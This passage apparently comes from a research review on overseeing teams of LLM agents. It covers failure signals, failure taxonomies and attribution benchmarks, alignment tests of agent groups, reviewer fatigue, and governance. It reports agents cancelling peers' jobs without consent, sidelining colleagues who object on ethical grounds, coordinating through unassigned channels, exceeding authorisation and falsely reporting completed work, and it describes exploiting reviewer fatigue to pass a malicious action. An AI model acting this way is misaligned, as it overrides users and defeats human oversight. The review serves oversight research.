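| Work never finishes | Share of the budget spent on unfinished jobs | Paliskara and colleagues | No | A long job is on schedule but not yet done |

The check for unread messages suits live use because a false alarm only makes the agent read a message it didn't need before placing its order. A false alarm that stopped every job on a cluster would do far more damage, so a check that could trigger such a stop would need better evidence.

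Inactivity alone is a weak signal, as the clinic experiment shows. Agents running on GPT-5.6-terra without a message channel often returned empty replies, and after five in a row the software retired the agent for the rest of the run. When patients gave all the urgent facts in one call, an average of 6.7 agents per run stopped this way, yet no call went unanswered. When the facts came in over several calls, only 4.8 agents per run stopped, but 75 calls across 60 runs went to agents that had already stopped. Those callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. The number of calls to stopped agents would therefore be a better warning sign than the number of stopped agents.

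Cancellations are easy to count because the cluster's log names the agent behind each one. Checking consent is harder, because someone has to read the messages and decide whether the owner agreed. Cancellations without consent show that an agent ignored a user's wishes, but they don't show that a team is wasting the budget, since takeovers usually went with higher scores in the runs that Paliskara and colleagues studied.

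The share of the budget spent on unfinished work is known for certain only at the deadline, when it is too late to help. A check during the run could compare the tokens that the current jobs still need with the tokens left. In the scenario with 92 jobs, which needed almost three times the budget, this check could have raised an alarm within half an hour, when the jobs had used less than a tenth of the tokens. Some alarms would be false, because the agents might already be planning to cancel some of the jobs. Nobody seems to have tested this check.

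The level of a reserve can also give early warning. When the four agents take 3 units each, the stock falls below 90% of its most productive level after three rounds. Cutting back to just under 2.5 units each would then stop the decline, a much smaller cut than they would need after ten rounds.

These signals depend on accurate readings. In the merge-queue scenario, the agents warned in their notes that a dashboard showed fewer tests waiting than there were, so an overseer who relied on it could have missed an overload.

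Live alarms exist for other kinds of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared 11 monitors on agents' runs at the same false-alarm rate, because any monitor can catch more failures by raising more alarms. On 58 runs with badly formatted data, a new check on content raised detection from 7% to 90%. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes real-time monitoring of whole teams, but for failures such as invented facts and malicious instructions. Neither paper tests the six signals above.

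### Classifying failures afterwards

Researchers have done more work on diagnosing failures after a run ends. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the best-known classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST's 14 failure types fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, such as an agent disobeying its task specification or repeating a step. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds information or ignores what another says. The rest concern verification, such as when an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

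The dataset has 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. The agreement between annotators was 0.88 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the annotators agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. The 0.88 comes from three people labelling only 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the dataset, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.77. The teams ran on models that are now well out of date, so the frequencies in the dataset are mainly of historical interest.

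MAST's categories have lasted better, but they don't cover every team. The agent teams studied for MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some MAST types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Other failures appear instead, such as never discovering that a teammate has a useful ability. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting team, members converged on a midpoint between their views, which didn't fit any one type cleanly. MAST also has no type for a reserve that runs out because every agent takes slightly too much.

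A MAST label would also be an unreliable warning of failure, because the same mistakes occur in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that with Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result, occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

Suppose one run in five fails. Out of 100 runs with Gemini 3 Flash, an alarm based on this label would go off in about 13 of the 20 failures and 11 of the 80 successes, so a little more than half of its alarms would be correct. With GPT-OSS-120B, it would go off in 19 of the 20 failures but also in 40 of the 80 successes, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

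### Finding the agent and step responsible

After a failure, an overseer may want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. A method reads the log of a failed run and names one agent and one step. The right answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z(i) is 1 when the run would still fail after someone corrected step i, and 0 when it would succeed, the decisive step is

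i* = min{i : Z(i) = 0}

Suppose one agent looks up the wrong date at step 4, another uses it in a calculation at step 9, and a third gives the wrong answer at step 12. The failure becomes visible at step 12, but the decisive error is at step 4. For the benchmark, experts used their judgment to agree on the decisive errors, without rerunning the teams.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 58 logs from a hand-designed team and 126 from teams assembled by an algorithm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of those methods, including the paper's own, EMFA.

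| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The methods from 2025 often identified the agent responsible for a failure but did little or no better than chance at finding the step where the error occurred. EMFA first works out which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces the error back from the final answer. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These two searches give at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the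 failure. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

EMFA's results used GPT-4o, an old model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted newer models and did about as well. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-crafted logs. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted logs, so they aren't directly comparable with EMFA's, and the lead over EMFA could be due to chance. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method, which found the right step in 50.0% of logs overall and the right agent in 72.3%.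 By late 2026, the best methods still missed the exact step about half the time, and more often on the hand-crafted logs.

A guess that is only a few steps off might still help an overseer who can read the surrounding steps. But a third of the hand-crafted logs have 59 steps or more, and in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, many guesses on these logs were more than 30 steps off.

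Models may have more of the relevant information than their answers show. Prompted in three different ways, the small model Qwen 7B found the right step in at most 14.3% of the algorithm-generated logs. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and it found the right step in 47.6%. Part of the difference may come from patterns specific to the benchmark, because the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not.

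The cost of analysing logs is another obstacle. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that teams of Opus 5 agents process about 3.4 billion tokens when they run each of the benchmark's 74 scenarios once, or 46 million per run. This counts text that the agents reread, so the logs would be smaller, but still expensive to analyse. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that uses a language model only to encode the steps, and a smaller model to find the error.

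A failure at a shared bottleneck may have no decisive step. When four agents each take slightly too much from a reserve, correcting any one withdrawal only delays the point at which the reserve runs out. The run has no decisive error under the benchmark's definition, but a method that always attributes failure to a single agent will still attribute it to one of the four.

### Testing groups as groups

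Agents that follow their guidelines when working alone may not follow them when working as a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with "AI organisations", teams whose members have different roles and a common goal. Each of the 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical one.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal. The experimenters based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In one, the consultancy had to propose how to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a system. One was a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views, and the other was a policy for treating possible sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight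 times as much as discharging them. In the consultancy tasks, the experimenters also gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

Language models graded the proposals, scoring ethics against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The software tasks had numerical measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

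| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap. With refusals excluded, the difference for Opus 4.1 fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also gave the organisations lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

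The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical constraints that weren't in their instructions. When an agent raised a concern, its colleagues often ignored the concern and then left the agent out of later emails. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. An overseer could check the message log for agents that stop receiving messages after they object, although this might also happen because an agent has finished its part.

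The experiment shows that such gaps can occur, but not how common they are, since Shen and colleagues chose tasks where the goals conflicted. The gap also depends on the model. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, and with Opus 4.5 it nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. On the third, the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same. A developer therefore can't tell from a better score for one agent whether a team of them will improve as much.

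Few developers publish tests of groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson counted the multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers release with their models, and found only Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and some basic tests for Opus 5. In one 2026 incident, agents coordinated through channels that nobody had assigned to them. An overseer watching only the official channels could have missed this.

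### Missing tools and the case for fewer agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists research that the foundation wants to fund, which suggests what overseers still lack. The list includes ways to detect unwanted coordination from partial records, ideally without exposing private data, and ways to trace a failure to particular agents, interactions or delegation chains. It also includes displays that let a person explore a large group of agents while it is running, and tests in which groups of agents try to get around the safeguards.

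Other items on the list would let an overseer act on a signal. Limiting how often agents can act would help with a flooded queue, and staggering their actions would help when copies of one model all choose the same server. A circuit breaker, which halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, is more drastic. It could stop agents from depleting a reserve, but a false alarm would stop everyone's work.

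Designers can avoid some of this monitoring by using fewer agents. A single agent has no teammates, so it can't leave their messages unread or cancel their jobs. Using one may not reduce performance much, since Cemri and colleagues note that teams often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) likewise conclude in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, that coordination overhead often cancels the benefits of working together, although only two of those papers were mainly about coordination.

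Using a single agent isn't always possible, because nobody can merge the agents that different people or companies bring to the same clinic or codebase. A single agent can also handle a shared budget badly, as Sonnet 5 did on the token-budget tasks, so an overseer would still need to watch how much of the budget it used on jobs that would never finish.

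## Human reviewers as a bottleneck

The people who approve or check agents' work are also a shared resource, and each added agent gives them more to check. Suppose a reviewer can check ten items an hour and each agent submits an average of two. Four agents submit eight an hour, so the reviewer keeps up. A fifth brings the total to ten, which leaves the reviewer no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell, so the queue grows without limit. With six agents, 16 items are waiting after an eight-hour day.

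To prevent this, the reviewer has to shorten the checks or do fewer of them. With ten agents, the reviewer would have less than three minutes per item instead of six, or would have to skip more than half the items.

The queue keeps growing only if agents continue working while they wait for review. If each agent stops until the reviewer has checked its last item, at most one item per agent is outstanding, but the agents sit idle while they wait. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run the fan-out. In its simplest form, it is the time a robot can work unattended divided by the time a person must spend on it, plus one. If each agent works for 24 minutes and then needs a six-minute check, one reviewer can handle 24/6 + 1 = 5 agents, and a sixth would not increase output.

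Managers face a similar limit, called the span of control. In 1933, the consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that a manager has to deal with relationships among subordinates as well as with each person. By his count, four subordinates create 44 relationships and five create 100, though the count doesn't measure how hard the job is. Reviewers have the same problem when agents change the same code, because they have to check each change and also whether the changes work together.

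### Approvals under load

Many agent tools ask the user for approval before they run a command. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue, where people stop reading these requests, a core weakness of this setup.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove they approve without reading, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic tested this more directly by showing 1,053 paid testers a request with a clearly dangerous command partway through their coding work. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

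The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real developers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the testers' poor performance, since about five in six approved the command even early in a session.

Older experiments suggest why human reviewers miss problems. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

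If reviewers get worse with each check, asking for more checks can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching the next one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Software scored 125 actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to a human reviewer. When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all the actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. This fell to 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by submitting 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. If the software sends 88% of the harmless actions for review, the reviewer will have done 44 checks before reaching the malicious action and will have almost a 40% chance of missing it.

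Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, and reviewers in the model make no mistakes when fresh, unlike Anthropic's testers. The simulation therefore shows how extra review could backfire, but not how many checks a real person can handle.

Sending reviewers fewer requests doesn't guarantee more careful answers, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

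Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. These rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. However, Yan recruited some of this group later, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

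Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request hadn't made clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

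### Code-review backlogs

Reviewing a code change takes longer than approving a command, so a backlog builds up more easily. In *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, found that the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer with high AI adoption than with low adoption. The median time in review was 441.5% longer, equivalent to an increase from two hours to almost eleven. The data came from 22,000 developers, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

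An earlier Faros study, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises, found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the two studies' datasets differ in size and composition, so their results don't establish a trend. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways that affect review.

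In public GitHub projects, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's in every month it covered. But a larger share of them had no recorded review, although this gap was narrowing. Overall delivery may also be less affected than the review figures suggest. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, a 2025 survey by Google's DORA research group found that AI coding tools no longer slowed software delivery, though they still made releases less stable.

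A short queue can mean that reviewers are keeping up or that they are approving work without reading it carefully. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research linking heavy workloads to both stalled reviews and superficial approvals. An overseer who tracks only waiting times would see the stalled reviews but mistake the superficial ones for good performance.

### Auditing, live monitoring and steering

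Reviewers can also miss problems because they don't see how an agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. It distinguishes auditing work after it is finished, monitoring it live, and steering it with instructions and limits set beforehand.

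In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's method.

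Such audits can take longer than a reviewer has. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the 7,230-word log at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, while the reviewer in the earlier example has six minutes per item.

A person monitoring live has even less time, so the lead researcher relied on a few quick checks. For example, a fly's left and right legs should alternate as it walks, so if they don't in a plot, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look fine when every label is one video frame off, which happens when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from 0 and one that counts from 1.

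Steering moves the reviewer's work to the start of the task. To write detailed instructions, a researcher has to foresee the agent's mistakes, while brief instructions let the agent choose the method. In a small trial at the laboratory, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions than with detailed ones but used fewer tokens.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers often provide a stop button or an approval request without meeting the other conditions. The fly example shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound method, but evidence from one laboratory can't establish how common these problems are.

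Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where users said an agent had carried out a task in a way they hadn't expected. They sorted the resulting 6,623 cases into 23 categories. In the most common category, with 15.4% of cases, the agent kept running without making progress. Only 0.6% of cases involved agents that created unnecessary subagents or gave them too much authority.

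These percentages reflect what people chose to post about, so they aren't failure rates. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples from each category, and the categories these users had experienced most often weren't the most common ones on Reddit. The users also tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across categories). They considered unauthorised delegation and false reports of completed work, among other failures, both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions from 14 to 17 people per category, who may have assumed that hidden failures are worse. But if the ratings are right, reviewers who read only the final output will miss some of the most serious failures.

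### Ways to ration attention

An organisation that can't review every action could review only the riskiest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would review unfamiliar or irreversible actions, and any with large effects.

This misses harm that builds up from small steps, such as the modest withdrawals that exhausted the shared reserves described earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

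Random sampling doesn't depend on a judgment of risk. If 20 items contain the same fault and a reviewer checks a random tenth of all items, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the reviewer recognises the fault only half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 64%. A single faulty item escapes review nine times out of ten, so sampling is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster, even though it works well for finding recurring problems.

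Limiting the number of agents reduces the reviewer's load. In the earlier example, a limit of four would keep the queue stable. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of subagents that run at once and pausing low-priority agents when the review load exceeds a set limit. Limiting the depth of delegation helps less. If an orchestrator creates 30 subagents that can't delegate further, the reviewer still has to check the work of all 30. Neither limit stops agents from putting more changes into each submission. Limiting the amount of unreviewed work would prevent this, but it would leave agents idle while they wait for review.

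Automated first review saves the most time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks potentially harmful actions before they run, and a person gets involved mainly when the model keeps blocking them. In tests reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

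In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Delegation makes consent harder to judge, because a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the work when the orchestrator delegates it and again when the subagent returns it. The default rules also stop an agent from changing jobs it didn't create. On the shared cluster, this rule could have prevented agents from cancelling their peers' jobs, but could also have blocked a cancellation the owner had agreed to.

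Human review may add little after an automated check. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Sending only suspicious cases to a person doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another part of Yan's study, a model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them.

Automation can also leave reviewers out of practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people and planting known errors in the queue. If a reviewer catches only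 12 of 20 planted errors, a short queue doesn't mean that review is working well. Planted errors can't show whether reviewers would catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Governance practices and legal duties

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that come under strain when agents work together.

| Practice | What it should establish | Why it gets harder with several agents |
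|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who caused an outcome | The evidence is spread across agents, and sometimes no single step was decisive |
| Authorisation | Whether an agent had permission | Agents delegate to others and may accept requests without checking the authority behind them |
| Oversight | Whether people can follow the work and intervene | Activity outpaces reviewers, and the reasoning is split across handoffs |
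| Evaluation | Whether the system is fit for use | Agents that pass tests alone can fail together |

They conclude that one organisation can apply most of the remedies itself if it controls every agent. Once agents from other organisations join, it also depends on shared rules and on records it may not control.

Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume of work, but someone would still have to piece together reasoning scattered across several agents' logs.

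The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues describe, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its output and override it. These systems must also log events automatically. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

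These duties depend on a system's purpose, not on how many agents it contains. A team of agents that screens applicants would normally be covered, while one that fixes ordinary software usually would not. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for many uses.

EU data-protection law also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can often demand human intervention. Under regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so a decision would still fall under these rules if an employee approved every rejection without reading it.

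The AI Act sets no maximum number of agents per reviewer. Its general logging rules also don't specify the delegation numbers and resource amounts that an overseer would need to trace a failure at a shared bottleneck. An organisation could therefore keep the required logs and still be unable to tell whose request used up the budget.
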